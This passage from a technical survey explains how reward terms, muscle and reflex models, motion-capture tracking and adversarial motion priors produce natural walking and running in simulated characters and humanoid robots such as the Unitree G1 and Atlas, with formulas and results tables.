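Several of the same researchers added such incentives three years later. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, trained four muscle-driven bodies to walk at 1.2 meters per second with the reward

r = r_speed − c_effort − c_pain

Muscle activity is the main part of the effort term. Its weight rises only while the policy performs well, because a high weight at the start prevented learning. The pain term penalizes ground forces above 1.2 times body weight and torque against the joints' end stops. Without this term, a policy could save effort by pushing the knee backward past straight and letting the joint's end stop hold the leg up. In a person, that would strain the tissue around the knee.

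The researchers judged the gaits by the share of the stride in which the hip, knee and ankle angles stayed within the range of human data. The best policy for a three-dimensional body with 22 muscles scored 73%, and the best for a body with 90 muscles scored 50%. Leaving out the pain term produced the worst joint movements. Policies rewarded for speed alone matched human gaits less well than those trained with the full reward, and they used more muscle activity. The researchers suspected that saving energy is not enough to produce a human gait with a learning method as flexible as reinforcement learning. They used no human recordings during training, but they chose the reward weights by comparing the resulting gaits with human data.

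For running at maximum speed, they dropped the effort term and rewarded speed directly. They still needed the pain term, and they had to add a penalty for collisions between limbs, because the bodies often crossed their legs and hopped.

One comparison does suggest that realism helps. A body with 80 muscles, in a simulator with simpler muscles and tendons that do not stretch, scored 43% and swayed from side to side. But it also differed from the 90-muscle body in muscle layout and foot shape, so we can't tell which difference caused the result.

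### A sprint from a reward for speed

Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026), in *Lambda-Hold Control*, needed neither penalty. They used the same 90-muscle body, which has 21 degrees of freedom and no arms, and rewarded it at each step with

r = exp(vₓ) · exp(−(v_z/0.1)²)

where vₓ is forward speed and v_z is sideways speed, both in meters per second. Drifting sideways at 0.1 meters per second cuts the reward to 37%. There is no explicit bonus for staying up, but the reward is always positive, so a fall that ends the episode always costs something. An episode also ends if the head drops below 0.9 meters, which rules out crawling.

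The main change was in what the policy commands. Instead of exciting each muscle directly, it sets a threshold length λ for each muscle, and a formula modeled on the stretch reflex computes the excitation:

e = 50(ℓ − λ) + 0.1 · max(0, v), limited to between 0 and 1

Here ℓ is the muscle's current length and v is the speed at which it is lengthening, both relative to the length at which it produces the most force. If λ is 1.00 and the muscle is not lengthening, it is not excited at a length of 1.00, half excited at 1.01 and fully excited at 1.02. The idea comes from physiologist Anatol Feldman's equilibrium-point hypothesis, which holds that the nervous system controls movement by shifting thresholds like λ.

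The skeleton links the muscles, although the formula does not. When the leg swings, muscles with similar functions stretch together, so they switch on together. As a result, a random change to the thresholds tends to produce a coordinated movement instead of canceling out.

The policy sets new thresholds whenever a foot lands or leaves the ground, and usually once more about halfway to the next landing or liftoff. It makes about eight decisions per stride, and no threshold stays fixed longer than 0.15 seconds. Between decisions, the reflex formula updates the excitations every 0.01 seconds.

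After about an hour of training on one workstation, the body ran at around 4.0 meters per second, and its top speed was about 4.7. Its legs alternated evenly, although neither the reward nor the controller enforced symmetry. Lee and colleagues trained four other controllers on the same body with the same reward:

| Controller | What the policy commands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain control | 90 excitations, at every step | One or two steps, then a dive to the ground |
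| Muscle synergies | 30 signals, 20 of which drive fixed groups of leg muscles | One or two steps, then a dive to the ground |
| Held excitations | 90 excitations, at the same moments as lambda-hold | About 10 times the return of plain control |
| DEP-RL | 90 excitations, with DEP taking over at times during training | About 2.6 m/s, trunk leaning far forward, markedly asymmetric |
| Lambda-hold | 90 threshold lengths, at foot contacts and between them | About 4.7 m/s, even strides |

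Holding the commands therefore helped, but the reflex formula mattered more, because the return with held excitations was still less than a tenth of the return with lambda-hold. But ratios of return exaggerate differences in speed, since the reward grows exponentially with speed. A step at 4.7 meters per second gives a reward of about 110, and a step at 2.6 meters per second gives about 13.

DEP-RL was tested with this reward and nearly default settings, so the result doesn't show the best it can do. In 2025 experiments by Schumacher and colleagues that also used DEP, the 90-muscle body reached 6.49 meters per second with stronger muscles and the penalties for pain and collisions.

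### How human the sprint is

Lee and colleagues compared the sprint with recordings of people running on treadmills at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 meters per second. The vertical force on the foot rose and fell once per step, as in human running, and its size was similar at every speed. The joint angle curves had roughly the right shape, but their range was too small at higher speeds. At 2.5 meters per second, the knee of the model's swinging leg bent to 85 degrees, compared with 93 in people. People bend it further as they speed up, to 117 degrees at 4.5 meters per second, but the model did not. The model's hip flexion also fell below the human range at the two higher speeds.

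The simulated body explains much of this, as well as the modest top speed, at which 100 meters would take about 21 seconds. The hip muscles shorten so fast when swinging the leg forward that they produce only a quarter to a third of the force they could exert when still. When the researchers gradually doubled the maximum speed at which muscles could shorten, the top speed rose to about 6.5 meters per second. They made this change to find what limited the speed, and did not present it as a better model of a person because they had not matched the new value to measurements.

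They also compared muscle activity with electrical recordings from 19 people running at 5.0 meters per second. The average correlation over 11 muscles was 0.42:

| Muscles | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Calf: soleus and two heads of gastrocnemius | 0.80 to 0.87 |
| Hamstrings | 0.52 and 0.62 |
| Gluteus maximus (buttock) | 0.50 |
| Rectus femoris (front of thigh) | 0.49 |
| Vastus medialis and lateralis (front of thigh) | 0.00 and 0.27 |
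| Gluteus medius (side of hip) | 0.19 |
| Tibialis anterior (shin) | −0.44 |

The shin muscle was active while the leg swung forward, whereas in the human runners it was most active just after the foot landed. The correlations reflect only timing and shape, because the researchers scaled each curve to its own peak. A moderate correlation is respectable for a controller trained without human data. In an earlier study of walking, two standard methods for estimating muscle activity from recorded motion rarely exceeded a correlation of 0.5; one did so in 6 of 40 cases and the other in 11.

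*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers on 22 tasks with a 416-muscle body and found that a higher success rate did not necessarily bring muscle activity closer to human recordings. Controlling such a complex body also remained difficult. On six movement tasks such as walking, running and crawling, a standard algorithm without special exploration never succeeded, DEP-RL succeeded in 41% of attempts, and a method that builds structure into the muscle commands succeeded in 81%.

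### Learning on top of reflexes

*Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* relies much more on built-in reflexes. Its controller divides the stride into five phases and uses preset rules to adjust each muscle's excitation based on the length, speed and force of that muscle and others. These rules can already produce walking. The policy adjusts only four of their settings, which affect leg swing, knee support and ankle push-off.

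The researchers simulated a two-dimensional body with 18 muscles and scored how closely its joint angles and ground forces kept to human ranges, with 100 meaning they never strayed outside them. Averaged over three walking speeds, the reflex-based policy scored 88 for joint angles, direct muscle control 66 and DEP-RL 48. The gap was wider for ground forces. At 1.0 meter per second, direct control scored 82 for joint angles but 28 for ground forces, so a gait can look fairly human while the feet press on the ground quite differently from a person's. The reflex-based policy scored 90 on both.

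Learning made the reflexes more adaptable. When the researchers weakened the soleus, a calf muscle, to 83% of its strength, the same policy slowed from 1.20 to 0.95 meters per second but kept walking for the full 25 seconds. A controller with fixed reflex settings fell after 1.3 seconds. But the reward was complex, with one term for speed and eight penalties, including ones for joint-limit torque, unnecessary muscle activity and an unsteady pelvis.

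### Walking downhill on flat ground

Engineers have built two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors, powered only by gravity and the swing of their legs. This is called passive dynamic walking. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, used the principle to train the motor-driven Unitree G1. Early in training, they tilted gravity by 5 degrees, which pushed the robot forward on flat ground with a force of about 9% of its weight, as if it were walking downhill. They then gradually reduced the tilt to zero.

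Yu and colleagues had also used forces that fade, mainly to make a demanding task learnable. Choi and colleagues wanted the temporary help, a tilt in gravity, to have a lasting effect on the gait. They combined it with temporary rewards for moving forward within a broad range of speeds and for adding little energy through the motors. In simulation, the final policies used 6.8% less mechanical energy per meter than the baseline at 0.5 meters per second, and 15.2% less at 2.0. At 1.0 meter per second they used 9.7% less, compared with 5.9% less for the same temporary rewards without the tilt, so the tilt itself reduced energy use.

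On the real robot, the saving from the guidance in forward walking was 4.5%, within the variation between trials. The saving was 16.3% when both the guided and unguided training included a motion prior learned from human walking. These figures measure economy, not resemblance to people. Choi and colleagues added the prior because they considered the coordination of torso, limbs and foot contacts hard to specify fully with reward terms. Their baseline reward already included terms for posture, smoothness and effort.

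### What the body leaves unsettled

Lambda-hold comes closest to confirming the view, but its baselines show that a realistic body was not enough. Under plain control, the model dived to the ground despite having the same muscles, tendons and reward. The remedy was clearly a better controller, though whether such failures come from the reward or from the search is a separate question.

That controller contains prior knowledge. Its reflex formula is a hypothesis about how nerves drive muscles, based on a theory that physiologists dispute. Some critics argue that fast movements would require implausibly complicated threshold commands. Lee and colleagues reply that eight updates per stride were enough for a sprint, though they present their controller as a demonstration, not a claim about the nervous system. The controller also assumes a timing for the commands that suits movements repeated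 with each step. When the researchers instead held each command for a fixed time, the stride's duration settled at multiples of that time. They do not yet have a general rule for movements without a regular rhythm.

This knowledge still differs from a list of desired poses, because the formula and its two constants are the same for all 90 muscles and don't describe how a runner should look. The case for the view would be much stronger if the same controller also produced natural walking, jumping and balancing from equally simple rewards, but Lee and colleagues have not yet tested this.

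They chose sprinting because its goal of moving forward as fast as possible is unambiguous. At top speed, wasted movement slows the runner, so the task reward itself penalizes much of what looks unnatural. Far more gaits can produce a moderate walking speed, and the researchers acknowledge that any reward for walking contains a debatable assumption about what the nervous system optimizes.

The sprint also provides no evidence about flailing arms, because the body has no arms. None of the four bodies in Schumacher and colleagues' walking experiments had controlled arms either.

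Nearly all robots have motors and no muscles, so the difficulty is more basic for them. The learned limits of Jiang and colleagues could make a robot move more like a human, but only by forbidding torques that its motors can produce. A few robots are built more like animals. *Brain–body-task co-adaptation can improve autonomous learning and speed of bipedal walking* (Urbina-Meléndez, Azadjou and Valero-Cuevas, 2024) describes a two-legged robot whose motors pull on tendons, with one more motor than there are joints. After two minutes of random movements suited to the mechanics of its legs, it learned to cycle its feet in the air. When the researchers then lowered it until its feet lightly touched the ground, it moved along with no further training.

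## Tracking recorded motion: DeepMimic and its successors

A third approach rewards the simulated body for resembling a recording of natural movement. Reward terms and realistic bodies both require someone to specify what makes movement natural, either as a list of preferences or as a model of muscles and nerves. Researchers who take the third approach think nobody can specify this well enough, so they use recordings, which almost anyone can make. A recording includes the details that a reward for speed leaves out, such as how the arms move, without anyone having to list them.

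Peng and colleagues built their 2018 system DeepMimic on the argument that people are good at many physical skills but find it hard to explain how they perform them, and harder still to program the explanation into a controller. DeepMimic trains a policy by tracking, which means rewarding the body for matching a particular reference motion pose by pose.

### From a clip to a reward

A reference motion in DeepMimic is a short clip, usually half a second to five seconds long, stored as a sequence of poses. Most clips came from public motion-capture libraries. The performer and the simulated body have different proportions and joints, so the researchers first retargeted each clip, converting it to fit the simulated body. The clip contains no forces or torques, so the policy has to learn by trial and error how to produce the movement under gravity.

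The policy acts 30 times a second. It takes in the positions, rotations and speeds of the body's parts, along with a phase variable φ, which is 0 at the start of the clip and 1 at the end. In a repeating movement such as walking, φ then returns to 0. The phase indicates which pose is due. The policy's output is a target angle for each joint, not a torque. A simple controller at the joint then acts like a damped spring, pulling the joint toward its target while the physics program computes the next 40 small time steps. Finally, the program compares the body with the pose that is due and calculates the reward:

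r = 0.7 r_imitation + 0.3 r_task

The task term measures how well the policy achieves a goal, such as heading in a given direction or hitting a target. Policies trained only to imitate omit this term. The imitation term is a weighted sum of four parts. In the table below, E is the squared difference between the simulated body and the recorded clip, summed over all joints or over both hands and both feet. The last two columns show an invented example.

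| Part | What it compares | Formula | Weight | Example E | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Joint angles (radians) | exp(−2E) | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.65 × 0.368 = 0.239 |
| Velocity | Joint speeds (radians per second) | exp(−0.1E) | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 × 0.607 = 0.061 |
| Hands and feet | Positions (meters) | exp(−40E) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 × 0.135 = 0.020 |
| Center of mass | Position (meters) | exp(−10E) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 × 0.905 = 0.090 |

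The total is about 0.41 out of a possible 1. Errors this large would occur if each of the humanoid's 12 joints were off by about 12 degrees, each hand and foot by 11 centimeters, and the center of mass by 10 centimeters.

This reward penalizes unnatural arm motion much more than a progress-only reward does. For the standard humanoid running at 5 meters per second, windmilling the arms at full power reduced the progress-only reward by less than 1%. In DeepMimic, a single shoulder 90 degrees from its recorded angle cuts the pose part of the reward from 0.65 to less than 0.01. After weighting by 0.7, the loss is about 0.45 per step, more than the 0.3 that performing the task perfectly can add.

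### Where an episode starts and ends

A backflip is hard to learn if every training episode starts at the beginning of the clip. Until the policy can land, jumping ends in a fall and earns less than staying on the ground, and until it can jump well, it never reaches the mid-air poses that would earn a high reward. Peng and colleagues therefore started each episode at a random moment of the clip, placing the body in the recorded pose at the recorded speed. Some episodes begin upside down in mid-air, so the policy can practice landing before it has learned to take off.

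They also ended an episode as soon as the torso or head touched the ground, with no reward for the time that remained. Otherwise, most of the early training data would show a body struggling on the floor. To test both choices, they removed one at a time and measured the return as a share of the maximum:

| Skill | Both | Without random starts | Without early ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
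| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Early endings clearly matter for the acrobatic skills. Without them, the policy can learn to fall over and mime the movement while lying on the ground. Random starts also matter, but their effect shows more in the motion than in the return. The policy trained without them made a small backward hop and stayed upright instead of flipping, yet its return was only 8% lower than that of the policy that did the flip.

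A policy rewarded for imitating a backflip clip can learn to hop instead, likely because a hop matches much of the clip's crouch, takeoff and landing. A viewer would consider the missing rotation the whole point of the movement, but it affects the return only through large errors over a fraction of a second. A reward for resemblance can therefore still leave the motion underdetermined, though far less than a reward for speed does.

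### Skills, bodies and tasks

Peng and colleagues trained the humanoid on 24 skills. Its return was 0.985 of the maximum for walking and 0.951 for running, but only 0.640 for a headspin and 0.485 for a front flip. The team judged by eye that the undisturbed motions were nearly indistinguishable from the recordings. Although training included no pushes, the walking humanoid withstood a forward push of 240 newtons lasting 0.2 seconds, and the running one withstood 720 newtons.

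The method also worked for other bodies. For a simulated Atlas robot, almost four times as heavy as the humanoid, the researchers copied the joint angles from the humanoid's clips. A running policy trained on the humanoid failed on Atlas, with a return of 0.013, but one trained on Atlas with the same clip reached 0.846. No recordings exist for a Tyrannosaurus or a dragon, so an artist animated a walk for each by hand, and both policies scored about 0.98 or more. Tracking can therefore work for invented creatures, but it requires an animator who knows how the creature should move.

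Adding a task reward lets the policy depart from the clip when the task requires it. A humanoid trained only to imitate a baseball pitch hit a randomly placed target in 5% of trials, while one trained to imitate the pitch and hit the target succeeded in 75%. For a spinning kick, the success rate rose from 19% to 99%. Policies trained on the task reward alone also succeeded often, but they moved awkwardly.

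### The limits of a clip

DeepMimic's phase advances at a fixed rate, so if a push delays a runner, the policy has to catch up with the clip instead of taking an extra step to recover. Peng and colleagues expected that removing this constraint would make recoveries more natural.

Each policy also learned essentially one clip, which took about 60 million simulated steps and two days on an eight-core computer. The researchers tried rewarding the humanoid for matching whichever of several clips it resembled most. This worked for five clips of walking and turning, and the humanoid switched between them as its target direction changed. With very different clips, such as a front flip and a sideflip, the policy might learn only some of them.

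A clip can also be a poor match for the task. Atlas learned to climb stairs from a recording of walking on flat ground, but its gait remained awkward. Designers still had to choose the four parts of the similarity measure, their weights and the steepness of each exponential, so they used their judgment to define similarity to the clip instead of good movement.

### From simulation to real robots

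DeepMimic's characters existed only in simulation. Real robots have weaker motors and noisy sensors, and they can only estimate their position. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to the Unitree G1. Its reward has four equally weighted tracking terms, for the position, orientation, speed and rate of turning of selected body parts. It has only three penalties, for reaching joint limits, abrupt changes of action and self-collision. By comparison, Long and colleagues' reference-free reward for climbing stairs had 28 terms.

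The program moves the reference motion along the ground and turns it to follow the robot, so the robot does not lose reward for drifting half a meter from where the performer stood. The robot still has to match the performer's height, posture and speed.

The recordings were several minutes long and mixed easy stretches with hard ones. Liao and colleagues divided each into one-second sections and started more episodes shortly before the points where the policy tended to fail. With evenly spread starts, policies trained on three long recordings still failed at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance after 30,000 rounds. Training succeeded within 10,000 rounds with the new starts. The same settings worked for every motion. In simulation, the policies completed all 25 long recordings the researchers selected. On the real G1, they performed cartwheels, sprints, jumps with a full turn and a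 walk in the style of an elderly person.

*ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) used motion capture, ordinary phone videos and hand-made animation to train three real robots: the full-sized Atlas, the G1 and the four-legged Spot. The policy receives the next reference pose instead of a phase, and outputs corrections to that pose's joint angles. For skills with fast rotations, a virtual force and torque support the trunk early in training and fade as tracking improves, similar to the assistance Yu and colleagues gave their walkers. Each skill run on the robots had its own policy, which took about ten hours to train on one graphics card.

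The table gives the average difference between the real robot's joint angles and the reference for some of the 23 motions they tested:

| Source | Motion | Robot | Average joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Walk | Atlas | 3.3° |
| Motion capture | Jog | Atlas | 2.3° |
| Motion capture | Breakdance | Atlas | 4.5° |
| Phone video | Dance | Atlas | 2.9° |
| Phone video | Climbing onto a box | G1 | 4.2° |
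| Animation | Handstand | Spot | 4.3° |
| Animation | Repeated backflips | Spot | 11.0° |

The most telling result for ordinary gaits is that Atlas rolled from heel to toe, almost straightened its knees and slowed from a fast jog to a stand without stomping, although its reward had no terms for these features. Sleiman and colleagues consider them extremely hard to obtain through reward terms alone. Peng, Bao and Zhou, for example, had to reward straight knees explicitly. The observations come from watching and listening to the robot, but the small joint errors support them, since the recorded performer moved that way.

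The videos were noisy, with trembling poses and feet that slid along the ground. The policies filtered out much of this because bodies in the simulator cannot hover or skate, and the reward did not require them to match the trunk's exact path. The researchers could film a movement and run it on the robot the same day.

They also compared a single policy for many skills with Boston Dynamics' model-predictive controller, which repeatedly plans ahead using a physics model. In simulation, the two were about equally accurate at walking, with joint errors of 0.055 radians for the policy and 0.047 for the planner. The policy was more accurate at jogging (0.076 against 0.117), and the planner failed on three of the six motions. The planner must be given in advance the times when each foot or hand will touch the ground, which are hard to extract from noisy video.

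### One policy for hundreds of hours

Other groups have removed the limit of one clip per policy by training on very large collections of motion. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a single tracker for the G1 on 611 hours of motion capture, using 128 graphics cards for seven days. In a second simulator, the tracker completed 98.5% of clips showing types of movement absent from training. On the real robot, it completed 123 of 124 clips, with an average position error of 25.7 millimeters. The feet had the largest error, at 53.7 millimeters.

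A clip counted as a success if the height of the pelvis, hands and feet stayed within 25 centimeters of the reference. This mainly tests for falls, so the position errors are a better measure of resemblance. Enlarging the network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters reduced the failure rate on new types of movement from 2.0% to 0.4%, and the average position error from 27.7 to 23.8 millimeters.

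Luo and colleagues explain that tracking benefits from scale because every frame of every recording supplies an explicit target, so more varied recordings do not make the training signal vaguer. They expect a motion prior to do worse with more varied recordings because it has to measure resemblance to the whole collection at once.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report*, used almost five times as much data, 2,970 hours, most of it reconstructed from video or taken from public motion-capture sets. Their results suggest that the amount of data mattered much less than reinforcement learning. A medium-sized version of their model succeeded on roughly 73% to 74% of test motions, averaged over four categories, when trained on 300 or 600 hours, and on 74.7% when trained on the full collection. The final model first learned to copy the actions of an existing tracker, which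 gave a success rate of 49% and very jerky movement. Reinforcement learning in a learned model of the physics then raised the rate to 77% and cut joint jerk by about four-fifths.

With so many trackers trained on different data, comparisons are difficult. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, varied one design choice at a time on the G1 and found that some clearly affect tracking, while others mainly change the motors' effort, the complexity of training or the robot's ability to handle physical contact. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanTracker*, instead built a common test from 153 hours of new recordings by 24 professional performers. They tested SONIC, two other trackers from 2025 called GMT and TWIST2, and *Humanoid-GPT* (2026), which had reproduced unfamiliar dances on a real G1 without further training. None had trained on the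 new recordings. The table shows the percentage of clips each completed:

| Type of motion | GMT | TWIST2 | SONIC | Humanoid-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, such as walking and gestures | 17.0 | 60.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Highly dynamic, such as jumps and kicks | 36.2 | 39.9 | 82.1 | 86.9 |
| Interaction with objects or surroundings | 81.4 | 91.3 | 97.6 | 97.2 |
| On the ground, such as kneeling and rolling | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 32.9 |

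The best trackers now handle unfamiliar walking reliably, but they usually fail when the body kneels, sits or rolls. HoloMotion-2, tested later on the same benchmark, completed 28.7% of the ground motions. Some of Humanoid-GPT's developers also worked on the benchmark. Liu, Ma and colleagues left Humanoid-GPT out of their own comparison because its released evaluation code uses the exact position error of the pelvis, which a robot cannot normally measure.

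### Small errors and natural movement

Large trackers still learn from hand-designed measures of error, so, as with the backward hop, a small error may not mean that the movement looks right. Liu, Qi and colleagues asked six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics to compare pairs of simulated robots following the same reference, mostly for five seconds at a time. The raters first considered whether either robot fell or failed to complete the motion, then trembling, sliding feet, consistency and naturalness. They preferred the robot with the smaller joint-angle error in 80% of cases. A score trained on such judgments agreed with the raters in 91% of cases, and joint jerk alone agreed with them in 72%.

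Joint error is thus a fair guide here, and a better one than pose distance was in Zhao and colleagues' study of computer-generated movement, where pose distance barely beat chance. Some of the robot pairs may have been easy to judge because one robot had fallen. The learned score also had an advantage because it was trained on other choices by the same six people.

Average joint error misses some flaws that lower the learned score. On interaction motions, TWIST2 had a smaller joint error than SONIC (0.111 against 0.128 radians) but also a lower learned score (28 against 55 out of 100). A foot that slides a few centimeters or lands slightly late adds little to an average over 29 joints, but it is among the first things a viewer notices.

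### Leaving the clip

A tracker needs a reference motion to follow, but there is no recording of the exact walk a robot must make to cross a particular room. The simplest remedy is to generate the reference. In SONIC, a second network, trained on the same recordings as the tracker, converts commands such as speed, direction and style into a short reference of 0.8 to 2.4 seconds, which the tracker follows. With commands of up to 5 meters per second in four directions, the robot stayed upright in 197 of 200 simulated runs, compared with 86 for OpenHomie, a controller trained specifically to follow speed commands.

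Liao and colleagues merged the two steps. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible example through many small corrections, on movements from their tracking policies. At each correction, a formula for the new goal, such as the difference between the predicted speed and a joystick's setting, pushes the result toward that goal. The same network can then follow a joystick, walk to a point or avoid obstacles without retraining. It responded correctly to a series of joystick commands in 80% of 50 trials. It has trouble switching between very different skills and can get stuck in the current one.

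HoloMotion-2 can follow incomplete commands because its training hides most of the reference motion and the policy learns to fill in what is missing. With targets for only the pelvis, wrists and ankles, it completed 75.9% of the benchmark motions, averaged over the four categories, almost as many as with the full pose. It can also walk with a target for only the pelvis. Like a reward for forward speed, that target doesn't specify how the arms and legs should move, so the policy relies on what it learned from recorded motion. Liu, Ma and colleagues measured balance and speed in this test, but not how natural the gait looked. The robot stayed up for five seconds in 98.5% of trials but never went much faster than 2 meters per second, even when commanded to go 5.

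In *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, Wang, Mungai and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ZEST, use the recording only during training. Their policy for the G1 receives the robot's state and the place it should reach, but no reference pose or phase. Training alternates between two tasks. In one, the goal comes from a clip, and the reward measures resemblance to that clip. In the other, the starting point and goal are random, and the reward depends on reaching the goal, with no term for resemblance. Training begins mostly with imitation and shifts toward random goals as the policy gets better at matching the clip.

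They trained one policy for each of three skills, using a single video per skill, and compared each policy in simulation with a ZEST tracker and with a policy trained only on carefully designed task rewards. The tracker also received the robot's exact position relative to the box. For the first two skills, the robot's starting position varied by up to 2 meters forward or back, and its heading by up to 45 degrees. For climbing down, the starting position varied by at most 30 centimeters.

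| Skill and start | Tracking | Task reward alone | Imitation and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and jump onto box, usual start | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Walk and jump onto box, varied start | 17% | 54% | 62% |
| Walk and climb onto box, usual start | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Walk and climb onto box, varied start | 57% | 53% | 76% |
| Climb down, usual start | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| Climb down, varied start | 90% | 91% | 98% |

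The tracker's failures show the problem with fixed timing. When the robot started too close to the box, it was ahead of the recording, so it would jump backward to rejoin the clip and lose its balance. The new policy instead skipped the walk and jumped at once. The policy trained on the task alone rushed through in about two seconds what took the person in the video about ten.

Success depended on both imitation and training with random goals. Without the random goals, the success rate for jumping onto the box from varied starts fell from 62% to 27%. Without imitation it fell to zero, because the simple goal reward did not guide the policy toward a jump. Mixing both tasks fully from the beginning also resulted in zero success.

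This freedom makes naturalness harder to measure. The new policy's joint angles were further from the clip than the tracker's in all three skills when the robot began from varied starts. The researchers wanted some of that difference, since a robot that begins next to the box should not copy someone walking toward it. Because distance from a clip cannot distinguish a sensible adaptation from a clumsy one, the evidence that the robot still moves like a person when it departs from the recording is mainly videos.

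## Adversarial motion priors: learning a style from recordings

A body trained by tracking earns reward for reaching a particular pose at a particular moment. Designers often want something looser, such as a character that runs wherever a player points it and moves like the recorded people without copying any one clip. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) call this manner of moving a style. They argue that every collection of recordings is limited, so a body with a new task will have to depart from them.

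Adversarial motion priors split the reward into two parts. A simple task reward specifies what to do, such as moving in a given direction at 3 meters per second. A style reward measures how much the movement resembles the recordings as a whole, whatever the task. Designers don't have to choose which clip the body should follow at each moment, or decide by hand how much a wrong elbow angle matters compared with a misplaced foot.

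### From imitation learning to motion capture

The style reward is based on generative adversarial networks, a method best known for producing realistic images. One network, the generator, makes images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them apart from real ones. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

Ho and Ermon applied the idea to behavior in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). The policy takes the generator's place, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that a state and the action taken in it came from a demonstration. In the form later researchers used, the policy's reward is −log(1 − D), which increases with D. In theory, this minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policy's behavior and the demonstrator's, which is zero only if both produce each state-action pair equally often.

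Ho and Ermon's demonstrations came from simulated policies with the same body as the learner. Motion capture is harder to imitate because it contains no torques and the performer's body differs from the learner's. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) first showed on a simple walker that the discriminator does not need the actions, since the change from one state to the next largely reveals the action that caused it.

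They then trained a humanoid with 56 driven degrees of freedom on less than 30 seconds of recorded walking. When the discriminator received all the joint angles, the arms moved jerkily, perhaps because small errors add up along the chain of joints from torso to hand. The walking looked much better after the researchers replaced the joint angles with the body's speed and rotation and the positions of its hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis. Policies trained on single clips imitated the main character of a drunken walk and a chicken-like one, though imperfectly, and some clips did not work at all. Peng and colleagues later judged that adversarial methods of this period produced much lower-quality motion than tracking did.

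Merel and colleagues also found that recordings can help without any style reward. They trained a humanoid only to run forward, and it learned an extremely unnatural sideways skip when each episode started from a random pose. Starting episodes from recorded poses instead led to a gait that was still awkward but clearly more natural.

### How AMP computes the style reward

Adversarial motion priors (AMP) uses a discriminator to score transitions, pairs of successive states a thirtieth of a second apart. AMP describes each state by the speed and turning rate of the pelvis, the rotation and speed of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. It measures these relative to the pelvis and the direction the body faces, so the score does not depend on the body's location or heading. None of the features describes the task.

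The discriminator turns each transition into a number D. Training moves D toward 1 for recorded transitions and toward −1 for the policy's own by minimizing

E_recorded[(D − 1)²] + E_policy[(D + 1)²]

where E is an average over transitions of each kind. This squared loss comes from Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*. The older logarithmic loss can become almost flat once the discriminator is confident, which gives the generator little indication of how to improve. The style reward is

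r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

It is 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1 or lower.

Two additions stabilize training. The first, a gradient penalty, adds 5 times the average of ‖∇D‖² over recorded transitions to the discriminator's loss, where ∇D measures how steeply D changes as the features change. Without this penalty, D may still be rising at a recorded movement, so the policy can raise its score by overshooting that movement. The discriminator then adapts, the policy reverses, and training oscillates. The second is a replay buffer of 100,000 transitions from earlier rounds, which the discriminator samples during training so that it does not adapt too closely to the policy's latest behavior.

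The full reward gives task and style equal weight, r = 0.5 r_task + 0.5 r_style. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy controls the body for 4,096 steps. As in DeepMimic, episodes start from random recorded poses and, on most tasks, end early after a fall.
2. The program computes both rewards for every step and combines them.
3. It stores the new transitions and updates the discriminator on equal numbers of recorded and stored ones.
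4. PPO updates the policy to increase the return.

Training a policy took 100 to 300 million steps, which took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. The trained policy runs without the discriminator or the recordings.

### What the best discriminator measures

A short calculation shows what the style reward measures. For a given transition, let p_data be how common it is in the recordings and p_policy how common it is in the policy's behavior. If we ignore the gradient penalty, its contribution to the discriminator's loss is

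p_data(D − 1)² + p_policy(D + 1)²

The loss is smallest where its derivative, 2p_data(D − 1) + 2p_policy(D + 1), equals zero. The best discriminator is therefore

D = (p_data − p_policy) / (p_data + p_policy)

Substituting this into the style reward gives 1 − (p_policy / (p_data + p_policy))². The table shows some values:

| How common the movement is | D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | −1 | 0 |
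| Nine times as common in the policy | −0.8 | 0.19 |
| Three times as common in the policy | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Equally common in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as common in the recordings | 0.5 | 0.94 |

The ideal discriminator thus compares how often movements occur, not how similar they look, so it would give zero to a movement that differed from every recording by a single degree. A real discriminator is a fairly smooth function learned from limited data, so it gives similar scores to similar movements. A policy needs this smoothness to improve from a poor start and to earn some style reward for sensible movements that nobody recorded.

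A policy that reproduces the recordings perfectly earns 0.75 per step, and no policy can average more against the ideal discriminator. Recorded movements that the policy produces too rarely earn more than 0.75, so training makes them more common, which lowers their reward. The style reward therefore keeps changing during training.

### A choice between flailing and running naturally

As a made-up example, suppose that partway through training, the policy can run in two ways. Flailing earns a task reward of 0.95 and a style reward of 0.1, while a natural gait earns 0.85 and 0.9.

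| Gait | Task reward | Style reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flailing | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Natural | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.875 |

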